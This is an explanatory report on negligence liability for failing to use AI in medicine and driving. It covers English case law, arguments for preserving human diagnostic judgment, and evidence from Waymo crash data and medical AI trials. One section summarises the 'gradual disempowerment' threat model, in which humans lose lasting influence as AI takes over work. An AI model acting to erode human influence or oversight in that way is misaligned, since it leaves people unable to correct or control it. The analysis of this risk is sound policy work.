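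The other problem is that individual proof is sometimes possible with AI when it isn't with a drug. Nobody can find out what would have happened to a particular woman without the pill. But an expert can often rerun an AI system on an old scan, and the hypothetical mammogram patient's lawyer might ask for this. The patient would still have to show that the doctor would have acted on the system's flag. Rerunning the system is harder if the software has since changed, or if its answer depended on what the doctor would have typed.

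### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. The taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is Master of the Rolls, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), Vos lists three questions from the statement, including when professionals will be liable for *not* using AI to protect their clients or patients. Barristers drafted the statement. According to *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), they consulted experts including Ryan Abbott, who proposed judging people by what a computer would have done.

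The drafters concluded that professionals could be liable if a competent colleague would have used AI and their failure to use it caused a foreseeable loss. This needs no new legislation, because they regard AI as a tool, and professionals already have to decide with reasonable care which tools to use. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the statement's three examples:

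- A radiologist doesn't use a system that is extremely effective at identifying cancerous tumours and was available at a reasonable cost.
- An auditor doesn't use AI to look for fraud among so many similar transactions that people couldn't practically review each one.
- A solicitor doesn't advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

The auditor's case is the easiest, because without AI nobody checks most of the transactions. The solicitor has to do the least, since the duty is only to raise the option with the client.

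The radiologist's case is the closest to the dispute about accuracy. It mentions effectiveness and cost, but neither an official endorsement nor an explanation of each output, so it seems to require less than Berz does. However, Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) expects *Bolam* to remain central. If a responsible body of radiologists still worked without the system, the patient would have to persuade the court that those radiologists' reasons didn't withstand logical analysis. The drafters also say that reasonable care depends on the profession, the task and the situation, and that courts will need expert evidence about it. An "extremely effective" system may well satisfy the experts, but one a few percentage points better than radiologists may not.

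Professionals can also be negligent in how they use AI. According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a lawyer could go wrong by failing to investigate or test a system before using it on client work, not understanding it well enough, putting confidential information into an insecure system, or not reviewing its output. A lawyer who uses AI to assess a claim's prospects without telling the client is probably in breach too, and telling the client doesn't excuse carelessness.

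Clyde & Co thinks a duty to use AI may be hard to reconcile with this insistence on human oversight, particularly where the system is more accurate than the clinician. A duty only to consult the system would not conflict with oversight unless a court also treated every mistaken disagreement with the system as negligent, and the radiologist example doesn't require that.

The statement isn't law, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that courts will consider it and probably find it persuasive. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements. But few AI cases have reached the English courts, so no judge has yet had to decide what level of effectiveness is enough.

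Doctors might first acquire a duty to tell patients about AI. The law firm Kennedys suggests this duty could develop from *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that patients have a right to hear about alternative treatments. *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) limits that right to alternatives the doctor considers reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports the doctor's judgment. So a doctor who reasonably thought an AI tool was unproven wouldn't have to mention it.

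### Does Berz ask more of AI than of drugs?

Vos told an audience of lawyers to be wary of "illogically holding AI to a different standard" from humans. Berz's conditions raise a similar worry about poorly understood drugs such as lithium.

Berz replies that a doctor may not know the details of a drug trial but can rely on regulators having held the drug to clear standards of safety and effectiveness. AI has no equivalent yet. This is a good reason to demand information about testing before a hospital adopts an AI tool, and doing so holds AI to no higher standard than drugs. If AI trials became as rigorous as drug trials, the demand would be easy to meet.

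The demand for an interpretable output is harder to defend, because nobody expects a doctor to explain how lithium will work in a particular patient's brain. Berz could answer that the doctor prescribes lithium based on their own judgment, whereas a diagnostic AI may contradict that judgment, and the doctor then has to compare its reliability with their own. If the law requires a doctor to give up a conclusion, it seems reasonable that the doctor should be able to see what is wrong with it.

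But good evidence could give a doctor a reason to follow a tool's output even when nobody can explain it. Suppose a large trial found that when doctors disagreed with a particular tool, their patients did better if the doctors followed it anyway, and that this held for patients like the one a doctor is now treating. If that doctor knew this and overrode the tool without a specific reason, the decision would be hard to defend. Yet under Berz's conditions, doctors would have no duty to follow an opaque tool, however good the evidence for it became.

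Some of the problems that Berz wants interpretability to solve don't need an explanation either. One example is a mammogram for a woman with no symptoms. About 1 percent of such women have breast cancer. The test detects 90 percent of cancers but also comes back positive for 9 percent of women without cancer. Among 10,000 women, 90 of the 100 with cancer test positive, and so do 891 of the 9,900 without it. Only about 9 percent of the women who test positive have cancer, yet a doctor may tell them that they probably do. To avoid this mistake, the doctor needs the right probability but doesn't need to know how the test works.

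One common way to explain a model's output is to build a simpler model that approximates the original for a single prediction, so a doctor may be reading a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the original model did. Berz acknowledges that such aids can overwhelm doctors instead of helping them. A condition requiring that the doctor be able to tell when the tool is likely to be wrong would be easier to defend than one requiring an explanation of its answer. Berz already proposes a warning for patients who are unlike those in the training data, which would help to meet that condition.

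### Would an official endorsement create the duty?

If NICE recommended an approved system for a particular kind of scan, and its makers had disclosed enough about it, Berz thinks courts could presume that a doctor who didn't use it was negligent unless the doctor had a good reason. English courts already expect doctors to explain departures from established protocols, as in *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board* (2019). This gives endorsements more weight than they have under the new American restatement, where a patient can't prove negligence just by showing that the doctor ignored a guideline.

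A duty to follow an output would require more than endorsement, because endorsement doesn't make outputs interpretable. NICE could recommend an opaque system, and doctors would have to run it but could still overrule it. They would need a clinical reason to depart from an interpretable output.

Berz is closer to the people who expect a duty than the slogan "accuracy is not enough" suggests. NICE assesses clinical effectiveness and cost, and accuracy is a large part of a diagnostic tool's effectiveness. Berz would have an expert body weigh that accuracy first, instead of leaving it to one doctor during a shift or one judge years later.

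Endorsement of an AI tool could take a while. NICE's *Diagnostics assessment report* on AI software for diagnosing lung cancer looked for studies of people referred by GPs and found none. The closest available studies all had flaws, and it wasn't clear whether the software helped to find cancers. Endorsement can also go out of date, since a maker may update a tool after NICE has assessed it.

But the duty could arise without NICE. Berz accepts that once doctors generally regard a tool as reliable for a task, using it may become part of ordinary competent practice, and a doctor who departed from its output would have to justify doing so by something about the patient or a known limitation of the tool. A radiologist who preferred to work without the tool could then rely on *Bolam* only while a responsible body of colleagues still thought that acceptable.

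## The case for keeping human judgment even at some cost in accuracy

Berz asks whether a doctor has good enough grounds to rely on an AI system when treating a particular patient. Even if doctors had such grounds for every patient, it might still be worth keeping them involved, because their independent judgments help medicine find errors and improve. Froomkin and colleagues think a legal duty to use superior AI could eventually make diagnosis worse. They want doctors to stay involved even if this makes some diagnoses less accurate.

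### When AI takes over diagnosis

Developers train a diagnostic system on records of patients' symptoms and test results, paired with diagnoses or outcomes. In radiology, the recorded "outcome" is often just the opinion of a panel of doctors on whether each image shows a tumour. The system therefore depends on people who read scans well, and they learn to do so by reading scans for a living. If hospitals stop paying doctors to read scans, medical students will choose other specialties and few experts will remain.

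Froomkin and colleagues call the result a diagnostic monoculture, in which medicine and the law have settled on a single mechanised approach to diagnosis in a specialty. They describe a milder and a more serious version.

In the milder version, AI makes the diagnoses but human doctors still choose the treatments. Trouble starts when something changes. Suppose someone invents a scanner that takes sharper images. A radiologist could probably recognise the same tumours in them straight away, but an AI system trained on the old images might need a large new set that experts had labelled. The same problem arises if doctors want the system to find smaller tumours, or if researchers come to understand a disease differently. (It would be less serious if future systems could learn from fewer examples.)

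An old system can sometimes label data for a new one. A clinic could photograph a patch of skin with both an old camera and a new one, and use the old system's diagnosis as the label for the new photograph. With CT scans, this would expose many patients to a second dose of radiation. The new system might also learn the old one's mistakes. Developers could instead wait to see which patients turned out to have cancer, but that can take years.

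### When AI also chooses the treatment

In the more serious version, AI chooses the treatments too, so its choices determine which outcomes anyone sees. If it always recommends the same drug for a certain cancer, nobody learns whether radiation would have worked better. Froomkin and colleagues compare this to predictive policing. If officers have patrolled minority neighbourhoods more heavily, a system trained on their arrest records will send them back there, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions.

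Doctors can also change their goals, for example by giving more weight to a drug's side effects, while an AI system keeps optimizing for whatever measure of success its developers chose.

Froomkin and colleagues argue that nobody could be confident an AI system in a closed loop was still as good as when doctors first adopted it. They don't claim that the loop must make the system worse, and they see a greater risk that it would stop improving. They admit that human medicine has a similar problem, since doctors can't ethically withhold treatment from dying patients just to see what happens. But doctors can at least criticise each other's decisions.

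This was speculation in 2019. He, Xiang and colleagues tested a related loop in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026). They trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays, trained the next model on the first one's reports, and continued for four generations. Every model received the real X-rays, but only the first received radiologists' reports. The share of patients with serious abnormalities whose reports identified nothing urgent rose from 13 to 40 percent. Detection of fluid around the lungs fell from 83 percent to almost zero.

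In a similar experiment with written records, the models became more confident about their own text as they got worse at modelling real clinical notes. A developer who tested them only on AI-written records would have thought they were improving.

These experiments show the loop can do serious damage, but the conditions were harsh. The models were small by current standards, and each one after the first learned only from its predecessor's output. In a real hospital, biopsies and operations would contradict some of the wrong reports. He and colleagues acknowledge that real contamination may happen more gradually. They also found that mixing in real records reduced the damage, and suggest they may need to make up 50 to 75 percent of the training data.

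### Remedies that Froomkin and colleagues reject

Froomkin and colleagues consider many ways to prevent a monoculture and find most of them wanting:

| Remedy | Their main objection |
|---|---|
| Leave it to the market | AI companies would have to train expert doctors and keep them on staff between generations of equipment, and an MRI scanner lasts more than 11 years on average |
| Keep a control group of patients who are treated without AI | These patients would get worse care, and nobody knows how large the group should be or how long to keep it |
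| Divide patients among separate AI systems that periodically share what they have learned | Each system would have less data, so everyone might get worse care |
| Combine the diagnoses of rival systems, as forecasters combine hurricane models | High fixed costs and exclusive control of data favour a single supplier |
| Make AI explain itself better | This would help people to spot mistakes, but only while people still had something to add |
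| Tax AI or subsidise doctors | The right level is hard to set, and a tax could raise patients' costs or deny them a better diagnosis |
| Excuse doctors from liability for not using AI | Patients would lose the benefit of AI, and hospitals could still replace doctors to save money |

They are more sympathetic to using a tax on AI to pay for a small corps of expert radiologists. The corps would check the systems' accuracy, create new training data and respond to medical emergencies. It would cost less than preserving the whole profession, but they think it would be hard to decide on its size and budget, and to recruit and train good people.

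Another possibility is a narrow legal exception. Doctors would still have to consult the AI, but overruling it would count as malpractice only if the doctor had been grossly negligent. They would remain liable for failing to overrule it when they should have. The exception would remove much of the legal risk of disagreeing, and the disagreements would supply independent data. But doctors might overrule the AI too often, harming patients it had diagnosed correctly.

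### Writing a human into the standard of care

Froomkin and colleagues prefer to fix the legal standard of care as an AI diagnosis plus "meaningful" review by a human doctor, even after AI alone outperforms doctors. Doctors would have to consult the AI but would never have to hand the decision over to it. Those who overrode it would get no special protection and might have to show that their decision was reasonable, but a patient couldn't win just by showing that the doctor had overridden the AI. Courts would decide case by case what counts as meaningful review.

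Keeping human judgment in decisions made with AI has been compared to flying with an autopilot. Autopilots can make decisions too complex for pilots to follow, and pilots who intervene sometimes prevent accidents and sometimes cause them. Regulators still require pilots in the cockpit for the whole flight.

The proposal would be expensive. In the earlier example of a hospital with a very good AI, a radiologist's check cost $50 per scan and prevented $20 worth of injuries. Over 100,000 scans, the hospital would pay $5 million to prevent $2 million worth of injuries. Froomkin and colleagues admit that some people may be unable to afford care as a result.

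Human review could also lower accuracy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the AI misreads 20 of every 1,000 scans. A radiologist reviews them all and overrides the AI 15 times, correctly on 6 scans and wrongly on 9. Errors rise from 20 to 23. At 100,000 scans a year, that is 3,000 extra errors over a decade.

Now suppose that without independent radiologists, a fault in the AI could go unnoticed for five years and cause 10 extra errors per 1,000 scans, or 5,000 in total. If the radiologists would catch the fault at once, keeping them reduces total errors only if the chance of such a fault during the decade is above 60 percent. If the fault were worse or lasted longer, a lower probability would justify keeping them. Froomkin and colleagues don't estimate this probability, so their argument shows that human review could justify some loss of accuracy, but not how much.

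They also concede that the proposal may not produce enough useful data. An AI system learns from an override only if the doctor was right, and doctors who override it will be right less often as the system improves. They don't expect the rule to be permanent.

### Stricter liability for replacing professionals

In Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, Frank Pasquale, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, proposes that an AI's makers should be strictly liable for a patient's injury if the AI replaced the doctor entirely. If it only assisted a doctor, he would require the patient to prove negligence.

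His example is software for ordering prescriptions. One system warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly but leaves the decision to them. If the warning is mistaken and a patient is harmed, the patient could sue both the doctor and the software company, but would have to show that the company had been careless, for instance in updating its data. Another system blocks the prescription, and the doctor can't override it. If the patient needed both drugs, the company would have to pay even if it had built the system carefully.

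Pasquale thinks strict liability would give companies a reason to keep improving their products and would deter them from automating work that still needs human expertise. He wants to preserve a large workforce of skilled professionals who can monitor medical technology and suggest improvements. Legislatures could cap compensation to avoid discouraging innovation too much.

Pasquale's position is nearly the opposite of Abbott's proposal to relax liability for machines that are safer than people. Abbott considers the injuries a machine prevents, while Pasquale also considers the loss of human expertise.

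However, strict liability doesn't put a price on that expertise. Suppose the hospital's AI, working alone, causes one $400,000 injury in every 20,000 scans. Compensation would average $20 a scan, so the hospital would still save money by skipping a radiologist's $50 check. Patients also can't sue over errors that nobody detects, and undetected errors are the main danger in a monoculture.

### Losing influence through reasonable choices

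Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument about human influence over society. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. A government that needs people to staff its offices and serve in its army can't ignore what they want.
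2. As AI does more of this work, these systems need people less, so people lose some of their power over them.
3. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others, because economic power shapes politics and culture.
5. People could therefore lose their influence for good, even if no AI system ever seized power.

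Each company or government agency may reasonably delegate a task because AI does it better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this "accumulated delegation". It distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment, in which people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A hospital that relies on AI to read scans hasn't reached that point if it can still change suppliers or rehire radiologists.

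The argument is more persuasive for decisions that carry more power over society. Radiologists have little such power, so humanity would lose little influence if AI replaced them. It would lose much more if AI replaced the people who set budgets, judge crimes or command police. The argument therefore gives only weak support to keeping a doctor in each diagnosis. The worry about lost data is a better reason for that.

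Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people who dislike what is happening can organise and change its course. One example is the World Medical Association's demand that doctors keep final authority. But a strong duty to use AI would make such resistance harder, because a hospital that kept human decision-makers to preserve human influence could be accused of harming its patients.

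### Why case-by-case judgments miss the loss

The duty to use AI usually depends on how a particular patient would fare with the AI and without it. Under the Hand formula, likewise, the only benefit of a precaution is the injuries it would prevent. Losing one independent diagnosis injures nobody in particular, and its absence from a million records makes no noticeable difference. The same is true of each further diagnosis, so a hospital could justify delegating all of them to AI without ever counting the total loss.

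Antibiotics pose a similar problem. Froomkin and colleagues mention that antibiotic overuse has helped resistant bacteria evolve. A prescription may be right for the patient and still slightly increase the danger to everyone else.

The loss of human diagnoses is easier to overlook because its effects come late. When the first hospital replaces its radiologists, thousands of other hospitals still produce independent diagnoses, so little is lost. By the time such diagnoses are scarce and valuable, many of the experts have retired, and training more would take years.

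A legislature or health service could consider the total loss when it sets rules for everyone. So a doctor might be right to follow the AI under the existing rules, even though those rules ought to require more human involvement.

### Who pays for human involvement

A supporter of the duty to use AI can reply that human involvement harms particular patients for the sake of a vague future benefit. In the invented example, 9 in every 1,000 patients get a wrong diagnosis because a radiologist overrode a correct one. Their doctors owe a duty to them, not to collecting data, and would find it hard to justify the error to them as a way to preserve human expertise.

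The reply is stronger for driving. A crash is usually obvious at once, and people don't need to be expert drivers to recognize one. Driverless cars can therefore generate much of the evidence about their own failures, so the fear of undetectable errors gives little reason to keep people at the wheel when doing so would put pedestrians at greater risk.

In medicine, though, undetected errors would also harm real patients, even if nobody can yet name them. The harm to people today doesn't show that these future patients matter less, but it does suggest that society should compensate people injured by a policy that benefits everyone and look for a less harmful way to get the same benefit.

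### Cheaper ways to keep independent data

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so fewer of them develop the condition. If developers then retrain the score on these women's records, warning signs will look less dangerous than they are. Reserving some patients for doctors to treat without the score might be enough to prevent this.

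Their solution is a holdout set, a group of patients whose doctors treat them without seeing the score. The developers retrain the score using only this group's data. Under some simplifying assumptions, the total cost grows no faster than the population to the power of two-thirds, so a population eight times as large would have at most about four times the total cost, or half as much per person. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical *not* to reserve such a group, because otherwise everyone gets less accurate scores.

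In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) think that whether it is ethical to withhold a risk score for some patients depends on what the score predicts. Withholding a Scottish score that predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year would probably do little immediate harm. Withholding alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would be a "gross violation" of research ethics. Asking for volunteers doesn't solve the problem, since volunteers may not be typical patients. Withholding a score is also often most dangerous for the same conditions where an inaccurate score is most dangerous.

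A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's output, while every patient still benefited from the AI. At $50 per scan, reading 5 percent of 100,000 scans would cost $250,000, instead of $5 million for all of them. This would resemble the work of the expert corps that Froomkin and colleagues found attractive, and it is a strong reason to doubt that every diagnosis needs a human reviewer.

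But a yearly sample of 5,000 scans would include a disease that affects one patient in 10,000 only about once every two years, and rare findings were among those that disappeared in the experiments by He and colleagues. Blind readings also wouldn't show whether a different treatment would have worked better, because some patients have to receive that treatment before anyone can find out. The hospital would also need enough work for its radiologists to stay in practice and train their successors.

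### Human involvement in name only

Requiring a human to make the final decision may achieve nothing if that person just approves what the AI recommends. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that people have meaningful control only if they have the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest an output. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation gives people a role without real control so that they can take the blame.

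A nominal reviewer could be worse than none for preserving independent data. The database would record the AI's answer as a doctor's opinion, so future developers might think a human had checked it. A company might also get around Pasquale's rule and avoid strict liability by giving doctors an override button they had no time to use.

In a study by He and colleagues, two doctors edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were acceptable. The doctors rewrote about 57 percent of the text from the first generation and 88 percent from the third and fourth. He and colleagues argue that doctors under time pressure would let unsafe text through. That is plausible, but the study tested only careful editing.

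The danger that human review becomes nominal is a reason to design the human role better, not necessarily to abolish it. A hospital could require doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. That would produce independent data and make it harder to approve an output without thinking, but it would take longer than a quick approval. Burdens like this are why Kulveit and colleagues regard mandatory human oversight as a stopgap, since the people who bear them have an incentive to get around it.

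Courts would also struggle to tell whether a review was meaningful. A doctor who almost never overrides the AI may be paying no attention, or may be checking carefully and finding that the AI is nearly always right.

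## Is AI safer or more accurate in real use?

Every version of the duty to use AI assumes that the AI is better than the people it would advise or replace. The evidence for this is strong for self-driving cars, but almost all of it comes from one company operating in a few American cities. In medicine, AI has beaten doctors by wide margins on simulated cases, but the best evidence from real patients comes from a trial in which radiologists worked with the AI.

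### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, whoever was at fault. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes:

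| Crashes with | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three is a small number, so luck could account for part of the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes. An exact Poisson calculation, a standard method for counts of rare events, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 85 to 99 percent for that reduction. The interval for crashes with any injury is narrower, about 79 to 85 percent.

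Those intervals account for chance but not for errors in the crash rates for human drivers, which Waymo's researchers calculate from police crash records and mileage estimates for each area. They count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the company's cars use, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where those cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That adjustment is uncertain, but removing it would only lower the reduction in injury crashes from 82 to about 74 percent.

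The San Francisco benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, much higher than the 2.49 in Los Angeles. Even if the weighting inflates the San Francisco benchmark, Waymo's rate of 0.67 there would still be 73 percent below the Los Angeles benchmark.

The cars have not reduced every kind of crash equally. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had about 404. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes where they would have had 169, so these now make up almost half of its injury crashes. (The count doesn't separate the cases where the Waymo hit someone from those where someone hit the Waymo.)

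Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025, with similar results. Waymo reports that injury crashes fell by 92 percent for pedestrians and by 82 percent for both cyclists and motorcyclists. Reviewers can check the method, but Waymo still chose the benchmark and did the calculations, so agreement from outside researchers is stronger evidence than another Waymo paper.

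In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American car insurers, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies had to report even trivial scrapes that no human driver would mention, so the researchers reviewed 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22 percent that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, a reduction almost exactly matching Waymo's own figure.

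Deciding what a reasonable person would report takes judgment, and a stricter or looser rule could have changed the 68 percent figure. The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with those of the overall driving population. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, 2026). People usually claim against whoever they think caused the crash, so these figures reflect fault better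 than a count of all crashes does. NAMIC, a trade association for insurers, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently from human ones (Washington, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, 2026).

### What the crash figures leave out

These crash counts leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, which puts children at risk even when the car hits nobody.

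Waymo's average safety record can't show whether a human driver would have done better in a particular crash. The Verge (2026) reported that a Waymo struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica after braking from about 17 miles per hour to about 6. The child had minor injuries. A human driver might have reacted later and hit the child harder, or might have seen the school and already been driving more slowly.

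The figures also come from cars that had human help available. A Waymo can request information from a remote worker when it encounters a confusing situation, and the company says this has helped it expand safely. The record therefore supports removing the human driver, but not running a fleet without human help.

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. None of its five cities gets much snow. The comparison also pools crashes from every software version the company has used, so years of good results from older versions would at first hide a serious fault in a new one.

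None of this evidence extends to other companies. The insurance institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's vehicles, 10 involving those of Amazon's Zoox, and 10 involving those of other firms. But only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types at every company that reports to the federal regulator, which doesn't require mileage. This can show whether rear-end collisions make up an unusually large share of a company's crashes, but a company with an ordinary mix could still be crashing ten times as often as human drivers.

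Waymo's record also does not apply to driver-assistance systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise, which require a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. A law that required everyone to use "self-driving cars" because of Waymo's results would put many people in cars with no comparable record.

### Counting deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it thinks its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. If the human rate is 1.19 and a driverless fleet is exactly as deadly, the fleet would cause an average of 1.19 deaths over 100 million miles. The chance that it would cause none is e^(−1.19), or about 30 percent, so a record of no deaths over that distance is little evidence that the fleet is safer than human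 drivers.

The chance of a clean record falls to 5 percent when the expected number of deaths reaches 3.0, which happens at about 252 million miles. A fleet that had driven that far without a death would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was lower than the human one. Each death pushes the requirement up:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 252 million |
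| 1 | 399 million |
| 2 | 529 million |
| 3 | 652 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be just enough if no one had died in a crash involving one of its cars. But in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car was killed. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but a fair comparison has to count it because death rates for human drivers also include crashes they didn't cause. Counting it raises the requirement to at least 399 million miles. At the pace The Verge reported, more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in early 2027 if no one else died.

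These thresholds are approximate. The national rate includes rural roads and freeways, whereas Waymo's figures come from city streets. It also counts deaths rather than cars involved in fatal crashes, and the rate for cars is higher because one fatal crash often involves two of them. That higher rate is the right comparison for a count of every fatal crash involving a Waymo, and using it would shorten the wait for enough data.

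A smaller advantage takes far more driving to prove. If a fleet's true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, the fleet would typically need to drive about 4.5 billion miles to show any improvement. This is why the 2016 paper *Driving to safety* reported such large distances. A company with a modest advantage might replace its software several times before it could show that the first version saved lives.

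A government doesn't have to wait for data on deaths, because 3 serious crashes where 58 were expected is already convincing. Driverless cars could still have few serious crashes but an unusually high share of fatal ones. Waymo has tried to address this possibility by simulating real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are reassuring, though Waymo designed both the software and the test.

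### Simulated patients

Medicine has nothing like Waymo's mileage. The most impressive results come from tests in which no patient is present.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system it had announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Many earlier systems received all of a patient's details at once, but MAI-DxO has to gather them step by step, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. It simulates a panel of clinicians who decide what to ask the patient, which examinations matter and which tests to order, and revise their hypotheses as the answers come in.

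The system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Park (2026), writing for the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that physicians who could use textbooks and search the web got 36 percent right, and those without this help got 22 percent. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians scored 47 percent.

The reference materials matter because doctors had none in Microsoft's 2025 comparison. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that 21 American and British generalists diagnosed 19.9 percent of the cases without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, which is not how doctors normally work. In the 2026 study, letting doctors look things up closed about a quarter of the gap between them and the AI.

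The physicians in the newer study were still generalists working alone. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, points out that hospitals usually send patients like these to specialists or teams, neither of which Microsoft tested. The study shows that the system outperforms generalists on cases they would normally refer to someone else. That is valuable in a town with no specialists, but it gives a specialist much less reason than a generalist to defer to the system.

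Most of the system's accuracy came from its underlying language model. Sizov reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 alone, given only a short prompt, got 78.9 percent of the hard cases right. With the later GPT-5.5, Microsoft's simulated panel raised the score on the hard cases from 72 to almost 87 percent, but made no difference on the emergency cases, where the model scored about 85 percent with or without it. If an off-the-shelf model does nearly as well as a specialised product, consulting AI becomes cheaper, and cost becomes a weaker excuse for a doctor who never does so.

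Journals publish the hard cases because they are unusual and because someone eventually found the answer, so every patient in them has a disease worth finding. A system could do very well on these cases and still wrongly suggest serious illness to many people who have a cold.

Language models are better at some parts of diagnosis than others. In a JAMA Network Open study reported by HealthDay (2026), the models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but did worse at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor needs that list early, when there is still time to order the right test.

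Another study in Science, from April 2026, came closer to practice by using the records of 76 real emergency patients. OpenAI's o1 model identified the correct diagnosis at triage, the first assessment on arrival, in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 and 50 percent for two senior physicians. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that all the patients came from a single elite academic hospital. The model also beat the better physician by only about nine patients, and neither the model nor the physicians faced consequences for a wrong answer.

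*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in Nature Medicine, has a review table of recent studies of this kind. It concludes that the best models can match or outperform clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but that this does not show they are safe or effective in real care.

### Real patients

Breast screening has much better evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

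The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. Radiologists missed some of these tumours, and others grew after the screening. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18 percent. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse than standard screening if they could rule out a rise of 20 percent. The result narrowly met that test, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

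In the trial of AI-supported mammography, sensitivity, the share of cancers that the screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. False alarms stayed at 1.5 percent of women without cancer. Earlier results from the trial, summarised in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed 29 percent more cancers detected and 44 percent less reading work for radiologists.

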